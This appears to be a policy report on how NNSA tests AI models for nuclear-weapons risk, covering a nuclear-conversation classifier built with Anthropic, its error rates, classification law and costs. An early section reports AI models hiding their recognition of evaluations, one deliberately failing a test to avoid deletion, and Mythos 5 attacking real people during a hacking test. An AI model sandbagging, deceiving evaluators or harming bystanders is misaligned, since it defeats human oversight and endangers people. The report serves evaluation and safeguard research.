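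Question sets become less useful as models improve. Once every new model scores close to 100 per cent, the set is saturated and its scores no longer show which model is more capable. Many of the answers still marked wrong may then be due to errors in the marking scheme. Public question sets can also lose value when the questions end up in training data. A classified set should be better protected from that, but the laboratory still needs cleared experts to write harder questions.

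A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies AI deception, warns that a model capable of deception and of recognising tests might appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently after release. It expects this problem to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding what they have noticed.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites the UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Testers who searched its answers for such disclosures would therefore have missed most cases.

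IAPS also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. The same behaviour would be especially misleading in a nuclear evaluation, where a low score is reassuring.

Researchers can look for test recognition inside the model as well as in what it writes. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice. The judge gave 43 per cent of transcripts such a score, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour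 changed. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the model behaved better in the audit than it would in ordinary use.

A model may easily recognise a classified nuclear evaluation, since few ordinary users ask a long series of expert questions about weapons. Testers can place some questions inside realistic work and compare the answers with those the model gives when asked the same questions directly. They should also be suspicious if a model does well in neighbouring areas of physics but unexpectedly badly on weapons, or if its score jumps after fine-tuning. A laboratory that holds the weights could also examine the model's internal activity, but it would need suitable software and specialists who can interpret the results.

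When a model recognises a test, testers can also end up excusing behaviour they should take seriously. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident during a hacking test at the UK institute in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers simulated the test again, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

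Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that standard, a dangerous answer in a nuclear evaluation should count against the model even if the model assumed it was talking to a cleared tester.

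## Turning secret findings into safeguards a company can use

When testers find a dangerous answer, the developer usually has to change its model or filters without seeing the answer, because its engineers lack clearances. The developer also has information it cannot share, since checking whether a filter works in ordinary use requires reading what users typed, and Anthropic said it had to protect its users' data. Anthropic called this gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of its work with NNSA, harder than the technical side.

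### What the laboratory can pass on

A laboratory can report a finding in several forms. The more useful ones generally carry a greater risk of revealing something secret.

| What the laboratory sends | What the developer can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail for the whole test | Decide whether to release the model or add safeguards | Engineers do not learn what to fix |
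| A severity grade for each finding | Deal with the worst problems first | Engineers have to guess what caused them |
| A list of topics or warning signs | Build a filter | A detailed list may itself be classified |
| Example prompts | Check whether a filter catches similar requests | Engineers may fix the examples and miss the wider problem |
| A corrected label on a prompt the developer wrote | See where the filter and the experts disagree | Many corrections together could show what the experts consider sensitive |

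The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) gives the laboratory's reviewers a starting point for deciding what to release. It presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified, but that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. A laboratory can therefore name a broad subject much more easily than the particular step that worried its experts.

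If no existing guide covers an item, the question goes to the Director of DOE's Office of Classification, who has up to 90 days to decide on new information. In the meantime, the laboratory must protect the item as at least Secret Restricted Data. A developer could release another model before the decision arrives. To avoid holding up a whole report, the laboratory can put the secret parts in a classified addendum and send the company the rest.

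The same rule forbids officials from classifying nuclear information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. NNSA could not lawfully classify a bad result just to protect a developer, although it might withhold an unclassified result for other reasons, such as trade secrets.

Testers can tell a company much more when secrecy is less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, which leads unclassified tests, and its British counterpart tested filters that detect attempts to get round Claude's safety rules. Anthropic gave the government testers documents on how the safeguards worked, protected and unprotected versions of the model, and direct access to the filters' scores. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases. One of the testers' findings led Anthropic to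 restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness. Anthropic's account of the nuclear project does not mention NNSA experts trying to defeat the finished filter in this way.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built the nuclear classifier

The year of red-teaming led to a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email.

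NNSA first wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, though Anthropic has not said which level. Because the classifier runs on commercial systems, the indicators built into it are presumably unclassified.

Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones and labeled each as harmful or harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300 and reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to protect users' privacy.

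Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised the classifier based on their comments, and the two sides repeated the process. This let NNSA correct the classifier without seeing real users' messages. Its experts also never had to tell Anthropic whether an answer about weapons was technically right, which would have revealed much more than labeling a question "harmful."

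When Anthropic announced the project on 21 August 2025, it was already running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Anthropic says the classifier can identify worrying queries in real time, but it describes using the classifier to monitor conversations and does not mention blocking Claude's answers.

Anthropic's red-teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than a demonstration arranged in advance. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts the red-teamers sent, and a person hiding a weapons project would probably write less obvious ones.

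Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the classifier is still running. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was advertising for an enforcement analyst to work on radiological and nuclear harms. An analyst needs some way to find the conversations worth reading, so the advertisement suggests that nuclear monitoring continues, though possibly with a different tool.

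There is less evidence that other companies have adopted the classifier. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily do so, and the company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. Five months later, in January 2026, the Forum's research update *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* mentioned classifiers only as one possible safeguard, described substantial uncertainty about what further measures the field needs, and named no company using Anthropic's approach. This is only weak evidence that others haven't adopted it, because the update was about theft and sabotage at civilian sites, but no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier.

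### What the test scores imply

In the test with synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but these percentages are enough to estimate it. The only errors were the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

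0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Of the just over 300 prompts, about 73 per cent, or roughly 220, must have been harmful, and about 80 harmless. The classifier missed about a dozen of the harmful ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The calculation used for a clean red-teaming result gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7 per cent, on the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flags). The estimate for harmful prompts is firmer because there were about 220 of them, and the 95 per cent range for the detection rate is roughly 91 to 97 per cent.

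Both calculations treat the prompts as independent samples of what people might ask. Because Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples, many may have been alike, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the published scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to revise the classifier. Reused prompts would inflate the scores.

The overall accuracy of 96 per cent, which Anthropic put near the top of its announcement, depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4 per cent with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The error figures are also easy to confuse. Axios corrected its story to explain that the 5.2 per cent were harmful conversations labelled harmless, not the reverse.

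### How many flags would be false

In real use, harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are concerning, and the classifier catches about 95. It also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates, with the same 10 million conversations and the same detection rate of 94.8 per cent.

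| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

For about half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 100,000. Testing would take about 300,000 harmless prompts to show that, even if the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. Under these assumptions, a filter that labelled every conversation harmless would catch no harmful ones but still be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

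The calculation probably overstates the number of false flags from Anthropic's classifier, because it assumes that the classifier makes mistakes as often on recipes as on reactor physics. Suppose instead that one conversation in 1,000 is about a nuclear subject, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations in that group and none outside it. The 10 million conversations would then produce about 99 false flags and 95 correct ones. The result depends largely on how often the classifier wrongly flags conversations unrelated to nuclear subjects, and Anthropic has published no error rate for those.

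After the classifier flags conversations, Anthropic puts them through what it calls hierarchical summarization, an automated step that reviews several of them together. If this step cleared 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 95 per cent of the correct ones (invented figures), the 100,000 false flags in the first example would fall to about 1,000, alongside 90 correct ones. Staff could manage to review that many, and would find a real concern in about one conversation in twelve.

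Anthropic reports that when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The second step correctly identified them as harmless because it had more context. The classifier therefore produced some false positives in real use, and these can arrive in bursts when many people ask about the same event. Anthropic did not publish the number of false positives.

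A false flag does less harm if it only leads to a second review than if it blocks an answer. The user may never notice the review, although the company will have looked at a private conversation. If Anthropic used the classifier to block answers, the 1 per cent rate in the first example would interrupt 100,000 harmless conversations, including some with students and reactor engineers.

Missed conversations are harder to count, because nobody reviews a conversation that the classifier does not flag. Secrecy also complicates the review of flagged conversations. NNSA's experts could check the labels on artificial prompts, but Anthropic's account mentions no role for them in reading real conversations. Anthropic's staff decided that the flagged conversations about the Middle East were harmless. That was probably an easy judgement, but an uncleared reviewer could misjudge a more technical conversation.

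### Doubts about filtering

A more basic objection is that filters are too easy to get round. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added to a finished model "fairly porous". When CAISI and the British institute tested early versions of Anthropic's other classifiers, they found several ways past them, which supports this view. Anthropic says that it fixed the weaknesses they found and that several safeguards together work better than one.

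That reply is more convincing for a monitoring system than for one that has to stop every dangerous answer. Someone working on a weapon would probably need many conversations, and one correct flag could lead staff to examine the whole account. If the classifier had a 94.8 per cent chance of catching each conversation, independent of the others, it would miss three in a row about once in 7,000 times. The misses would not actually be independent, because a way of asking that escapes the classifier once will probably escape it again.

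Zhang and Henderson also question whether governments should concentrate on restricting information at all. They recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public sources. They suggest that if AI models let an average person do something similar, governments might do better to focus on the later steps between a design and its use. The Frontier Model Forum says it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own, apart from threats to physical sites and materials. If that is true of weapons work too, a list of indicators will always leave out some dangerous requests and include some innocent ones.

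Despite these objections, the classifier gives a company that already monitors for misuse a cheap way to decide which nuclear conversations to review more closely. The published evidence supports that use fairly well. There is much weaker evidence that the classifier would detect a skilled person trying to avoid it.

### If a model produces Restricted Data

A filter may stop a user from seeing a nuclear secret, but it does not change the legal status of what the model wrote. This causes little difficulty during a test on NNSA's own system. The law is much less clear when the model writes the same answer in an ordinary conversation on a company's servers.

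DOE's rule covers information in any physical or electronic form, so a chat transcript can be classified. DOE presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified. That is hard to reconcile with another provision, under which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that a private party generates without a government contract, and must do so in writing. DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, though it need not reveal any details.

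It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot's answer is classified before the Secretary signs anything. If the model only repeated a fact that DOE already classifies, the department could argue that it needed no new decision. For new information, officials must consider how widely known it is and whether it would help terrorists or other adversaries, and they cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. A correct answer that any physicist could find in a textbook would not qualify for classification.

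Criminal liability depends on what people at the company knew or intended. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can face life in prison. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe someone would use the data for either purpose. A developer that took precautions and did not expect its model's answer would seem to have a good defence.

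Zhang and Henderson are less confident. They see a high chance that a court would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data even if it had only combined public sources. They argue that the judge in the *Progressive* case assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once he found the article potentially harmful. Developers have also warned publicly that their models might pose nuclear dangers, and the government could cite those warnings as evidence of what the developers knew. But as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, the *Progressive* case does not bind other courts. It also concerned an injunction, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and the magazine's editors knew what was in their article, whereas a developer cannot read its model's answers in advance.

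Government contractors face a stricter rule. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it an offence for contractors and their employees to knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. The government does not have to show that they expected harm to the United States. Several leading AI developers sell to federal agencies, so this offence could cover their staff. A detailed NNSA finding would help engineers fix a model, but a cautious company lawyer might prefer a vaguer report, because the detail would give the company more reason to believe that the model could disclose Restricted Data.

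It is harder to say whether the weights themselves could be Restricted Data. DOE's rule defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals classified information". Zhang and Henderson argue that open weights might meet this test if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. They suggest that if a developer keeps the weights private and can filter the outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be classified.

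That distinction works best for a model that has memorised a leaked document. A model might instead work out a secret from ordinary physics, which DOE presumes to be unclassified, and get it right only once in a thousand attempts. It is debatable whether such a model "contains" the secret or only has the skills to derive it, and no court appears to have decided the question.

How the First Amendment applies is also uncertain. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also regard limits on releasing open models as prior restraint, which means stopping publication in advance. American courts rarely allow this, although the judge in the *Progressive* case did.

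If DOE classified a model's weights, the company would have to destroy every copy or move it from ordinary data centres to an approved facility, and employees without the right clearance would lose access. If the model were open-weight, people around the world might already have copies that the government could not recover.

A decision that covered only the output would be easier to carry out, but the output could remain in the company's logs and backups, on a reviewer's screen, or in data set aside for training the next model. Deleting every copy would protect the secret but destroy evidence of what the user was trying to do. A company that kept the evidence would be storing Restricted Data on a system not approved for it.

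Private companies can obtain a DOE access permit to use Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, classification and marking of classified information* requires permit holders to classify and mark any such data they generate or possess. Most AI developers have had no reason to get a permit, but DOE's general rule still requires anyone with material that might contain Restricted Data to get an official review before releasing it publicly. Applied literally to a chatbot, this rule would require holding back every suspect answer until an official had read it. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to give smaller developers a clear way to have their models evaluated.

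The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would make the rule expire after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. If the rule did expire, the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data and its criminal penalties would remain, but companies would lose the written procedure for deciding when privately generated information is secret.

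## What the work costs

DOE does not publish a separate budget for NNSA's testing of AI models, which it funds through Nuclear Threat Science, a subprogramme that studies the nuclear devices terrorists or foreign states might build. Only one budget request, from 2024, comes close to stating the cost.

### What the budget documents show

In March 2024, a month before NNSA began testing Claude, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked Congress for $153.2 million for Nuclear Threat Science in fiscal year 2025, $12.2 million more than in 2023. DOE's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) attributes the increase to a red team for open-source and commercial language models. DOE's plans for the year included dedicated classified cloud computing, nuclear experts who could work on AI, and research to keep the tests up to date.

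Congress gave the subprogramme $148.0 million, only $7.0 million more than in 2023, and the public figures do not show how much of that went to AI. The $12.2 million is therefore only what DOE once requested for a year of building and running the whole capability. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so other money must have funded the first six months of testing.

Later budget requests mention the work but don't give a separate figure for it. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) includes maintaining a framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. Congress kept funding for the Nuclear Threat Science subprogramme at $148.0 million for that fiscal year. DOE requested $200.1 million for fiscal year 2027, and its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes "timely evaluations" of frontier models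 a priority. But the subprogramme also runs experiments on nuclear materials, studies foreign weapons and assesses new reactors, so most of the extra $52.1 million may be for work unrelated to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), President Trump submitted the budget on 3 April 2026, two months before he ended DOE's duty to test models.

Congress may not provide the increase. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.08 billion for the whole nonproliferation account, about $310 million less than DOE requested. The committee's Democrats describe the proposal as a 12 per cent cut. DOE's request would add $154 million for counterterrorism and incident response, which includes Nuclear Threat Science, and cut about $132 million from the rest of the account.

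The government's larger sums for AI pay mainly for using it. A 2025 law provided $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The Senate and House Armed Services Committees (2025) described the purpose as research and support for nuclear security applications. The Office of Management and Budget reports a $1.2 billion AI commitment across the department for 2027, which it links to improving energy systems.

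Cost estimates for legislation are no more helpful. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) marks the bill's cost with an asterisk, the office's usual sign for less than $500,000. That bill calls for written threat assessments, which don't require secure computers or model weights. The office does not appear to have estimated the cost of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require testing at DOE. Executive Order 14409, which covers hacking tests, relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have to develop the benchmarks.

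### Costs that come once

A laboratory pays for a secure room, or SCIF, once, however many models it tests there. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the consulting firm Plante Moran, puts the cost at about $500 per square foot for a large SCIF and often more than $1,000 for a smaller or more complex one. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, published about a year earlier, gives a range of $350 to $1,000. Builders have to use US citizens, pay for constant security oversight and shield the room against radio signals. At $1,000 per square foot, a 600-square-foot room for a few testers and a server would cost $600,000.

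NNSA's own construction plans are a less useful comparison because they cover far more than a room for testing AI models. Its 2027 request includes $26.5 million to finish renovating an emergency-response centre in Albuquerque and build secure rooms there. A company might eventually avoid building a room by using one of the mobile SCIFs the Pentagon is planning, but it is unclear whether companies would have to pay, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

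Authorised computing can cost much more than the room. The 2027 request lists $25 million for Dirac, a high-performance computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It also describes an upgrade to Oak Ridge's classified computing for modelling uranium enrichment, but does not specify whether Dirac is part of it. Testing one finished model would not need a machine on that scale. The laboratory would also have to pay staff to get the system approved, and NNSA has not published a price for that work.

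Testing at the weapons laboratories can look cheap mainly because they already have guarded buildings, classified networks and cleared staff. If testers borrow a vault-type room and use spare time on an existing computer, Nuclear Threat Science may pay only for the testers' hours. Other programmes have paid for the rest, and they cannot use the room or computer while the test runs.

Tuolumne, an unclassified supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, shows how a laboratory can divide such costs. According to the Department of Energy, the nonproliferation research budget covers $15 million of the machine's cost, and a weapons research programme and a laboratory overhead fund pay the rest. The nonproliferation budget alone therefore understates what the machine costs. A fair price for a model test should likewise include a share of the cost of the equipment, even if nobody pays to use it.

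### Costs that return with every model

Each new model requires more expert time, another security review and, usually, new or harder questions. The laboratory may also have to pay for a licence and for the developer's engineers. NNSA does not appear to have published prices for any of these. The closest public figure for test design is the $12.2 million request from 2024, which also covered computing and staff.

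Clearance fees are public and fairly small. For fiscal year 2027, DCSA (2025) charges $5,890 for the investigation behind a Top Secret or Q clearance, or $6,361 with priority service. The less thorough investigation for a Secret or L clearance costs $455. Continuous vetting, which checks records for new problems after someone is cleared, adds $6.95 a month.

The top-level clearance investigation cost $5,355 in fiscal year 2025, according to *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, a post on a job board for cleared workers. The post also includes the cost of waiting for a decision and the fixed expense of running a cleared company. These can easily exceed the fee, since an engineer may wait most of a year and the company must keep a security officer throughout.

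### An estimate for one campaign

The table gives an illustrative estimate for testing one model for 30 days in a laboratory that already has a suitable room and network. The $5,890 investigation fee is a public price. The other figures are assumptions, and none comes from NNSA's accounts.

| Input | Low | High | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons experts' time for questioning and marking | 400 hours | 1,920 hours | $418,000 |
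| Cost of one hour of staff time | $200 | $350 | $361,500 |
| Computing | $36,000 | $288,000 | $252,000 |
| Model licence and developer's support | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Time to update the test | 200 hours | 1,000 hours | $220,000 |
| Engineers' and security staff's time | 300 hours | 1,000 hours | $192,500 |
| New Q-level investigations | None | Three, at $17,670 | $17,670 |

The low figure for expert time assumes five people working half-time for four weeks, and the high figure assumes 12 people working full-time. Marking 300 answers twice would take 150 of those hours. The hourly cost includes salary and overheads, and equals $360,000 to $630,000 a year for someone who works 1,800 hours. For computing, the low figure assumes one server running around the clock at $50 an hour, and the high figure assumes four at $100 an hour each.

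The total is the three kinds of staff time multiplied by the hourly cost, plus computing, the licence and any investigations:

Low: (400 + 200 + 300) × $200 + $36,000 = $216,000

High: (1,920 + 1,000 + 1,000) × $350 + $288,000 + $250,000 + $17,670 ≈ $1.93 million

With every input halfway between its low and high values, the campaign costs about $960,000, of which 69 per cent is staff time. The last column of the table shows how much the total changes when one input moves from low to high and the others stay at their midpoints. Weapons experts' time has the largest effect. That ranking depends on the assumed ranges, and if a developer charged more than about $418,000 for its licence and support, that item would rank first.

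If the laboratory had to build the $600,000 room for this campaign alone, the midpoint would rise to about $1.56 million. The room would add only $30,000 per campaign if its cost were spread over 20. A new laboratory therefore has a strong financial reason to test regularly, while one that already has the room can afford an occasional test.

The choice of testing method affects the cost even more. The estimate covers a question set and red-teaming, but not a randomised trial of uplift. A trial with 320 cleared participants, each working for two days, would take 5,120 hours. At the midpoint hourly cost, their time alone would add $1.4 million, more than the cost of the rest of the campaign.

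The $12.2 million DOE requested would have paid for about 12 campaigns at the midpoint cost if DOE had spent it all on them. But DOE also wanted to use the money for cloud computing and research, so it could probably have afforded fewer.

### Experts whom money cannot quickly replace

A laboratory could not quickly gain more people able to judge a weapon design, even with a bigger budget. A new physicist may wait months for a Q clearance, and must then learn the subject from colleagues who are already busy. The Department of Energy warns that the decline of the weapons programme since the Cold War has left the country without a large group of laboratory staff with hands-on experience of developing and testing nuclear weapons. It wants to pass on knowledge of one stage of uranium processing "before the permanent loss of critical expertise".

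Weapons work is also expanding. NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), told a House committee in April that the agency was modernising all three parts of the nuclear force (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers) at the same time, and had completed the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early. A designer who spends a month questioning an AI model is not available for that work, and a manager with a warhead deadline may be reluctant to lend a designer.

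Nonproliferation work competes for the same people even more directly. Nuclear Threat Science also assesses foreign weapons and possible terrorist devices, and the 2027 request reports growing demand for assessments used in security plans for new facilities. Members of Congress have brought up proposed cuts to the nonproliferation staff and budget, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NNSA's nuclear emergency team put off some training in fiscal year 2026 and does not expect to return to full readiness until around spring 2027. This delay suggests that the office responsible for the AI tests has little spare capacity, though DOE does not connect the delay with the testing.

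The high estimate for expert time is just over one person-year. That is small for laboratories with thousands of employees, but it would take 12 scarce specialists away from other work for the same month. Less experienced staff could mark the textbook questions and leave the specialists to judge the difficult answers. Involving newer staff in the tests is also useful training, because judging a model's mistakes gives them practice in assessing weapon designs, though this does not make up for a specialist missing from an urgent warhead project.

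### Who should pay?

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has disclosed who paid for the tests of Claude. DOE's 2024 request shows that the government at least planned to pay for its own red team and classified cloud. Anthropic may have provided the model for free, or NNSA may have bought access to it.

The testers are funded through appropriations, so they depend financially on Congress and DOE's leaders rather than on the company. They are more vulnerable because the AI work has no separate budget line, and DOE could cut it to zero without visibly changing the total for Nuclear Threat Science. The House Appropriations Committee (2025) describes a continuing provision that bars DOE from using certain funds to begin arrangements for programmes Congress has not approved and funded. The existing tests probably count as approved, since DOE has described them in its budget requests, but a much larger programme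 might need new approval.

Fees would move the cost to the companies that create the need for testing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas, is a precedent. The committee recommended $520 million for it in fiscal year 2026, with revenues set at the same level, so the net appropriation was zero. Unlike companies under the commission's authority, an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can avoid the charges by declining to take part. A laboratory that relied on the developer's fees might hesitate to give it a bad result.

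Congress could reduce that pressure by charging every large developer the same annual fee, whether or not the laboratory tested its model that year. The money would go to the government, and NNSA would decide which models to test. Such a fee would fit best with compulsory testing. Even then, the government would have to pay to test many open-weight models, because it would struggle to collect a fee from a foreign developer that gives its model away.

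Free access to the model is the smallest contribution financially. In the high estimate, it would save $250,000, or 13 per cent of the total. It could still give the company considerable influence, because if access is a favour, the company can choose the version, limit its engineers' help or withdraw before testing ends. NNSA could reduce that influence with a contract, even at no charge, that specifies the version, the testing period and the amount of technical support.

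Public money for the experts and the secure system, along with such a contract, would protect the testers' independence better than a fee for each test. The company could still contribute its model and some of its engineers' time. If Congress gave the work its own budget line, outsiders could also see whether the funding was renewed each year.

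## Testing more than a few developers

Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have taken part in NNSA's nuclear testing, though others may have done so without an announcement. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page on national security, describes NNSA as leading the government's tests for nuclear and radiological risk but names no companies.

### Who has taken part

The table separates testing a model for nuclear danger from two activities that are easy to mistake for it. "Unclear" covers anything from no contact to work that neither side has described in detail.

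| Developer | NNSA testing for nuclear danger | Research use at DOE laboratories | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirmed from April 2024 until at least August 2025; unclear since | Claude was available at two laboratories in February 2026; unclear since | August 2024, later renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Models on Venado, which the three weapons laboratories share | August 2024, later renegotiated |
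| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Planned to help install OpenAI's models on Venado; use of its own models unclear | May 2026 |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | May 2026 |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | None announced by May 2026 |
| Amazon | Hosted the tests of Claude; unclear for its own models | Hosts NNSA's cloud for Secret Restricted Data; use of its own models unclear | None announced by May 2026 |

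NNSA has tested more Claude models than the two Anthropic has named. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy and partnerships at Anthropic, told WIRED that NNSA had been red-teaming "successive Claude models" in its secure cloud and giving the company feedback. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces her remarks.

OpenAI comes closest to being a second confirmed participant. NNSA says Los Alamos worked with OpenAI on earlier projects that improved AI safety and assessed how well the company's models reason. OpenAI describes one joint project, which evaluates how scientists could safely use AI in biology laboratories. Neither account mentions testing what information a model could give someone trying to build a nuclear weapon.

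Defence contracts are no better as evidence. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, but those deals were for military uses of AI. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 covers hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so a company that joins it has not agreed to a nuclear test of its models.

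### The break between the government and Anthropic

Anthropic, the only developer whose models are confirmed to have been tested for nuclear risks, is also the one that the Trump administration tried to remove from government work. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's products within six months. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, described the order as the culmination of an unusually public clash over AI safeguards.

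The order disrupted much more than military work. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian science laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. The General Services Administration ended an agreement that had made Claude available across all three branches of government. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

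Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and announcing on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon, which hosted the tests of Claude, and Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia. Buntz (2026) found in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using the model without risking their government work.

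The courts disagreed about whether the government could do this. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked President Trump's order of 27 February. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to stop the Pentagon's blacklisting while it considered the case, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight the ruling.

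The administration was divided. A week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September, the appeals court found "ample support" for the supply-chain designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws.

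The California case matters more for NNSA. The surviving designation is the Pentagon's, and DOE is a separate department. DOE began reviewing its use of Anthropic's technology because of the President's order, which Lin blocked. NNSA therefore seems legally free to test Claude if Anthropic still agrees.

It is unknown whether NNSA is still testing Claude. Its last public comment on the subject appears to be its early March statement about reviewing contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. The card's summary of catastrophic risks covers chemical and biological weapons and the model's autonomy, but not nuclear weapons. The omission is only weak evidence that testing had stopped, because Anthropic published no results from NNSA even while the testing was under way.

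NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June, may allow testing to continue. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but it allows exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements". The Secretary of Energy appears to be able to grant these exceptions and would have to report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

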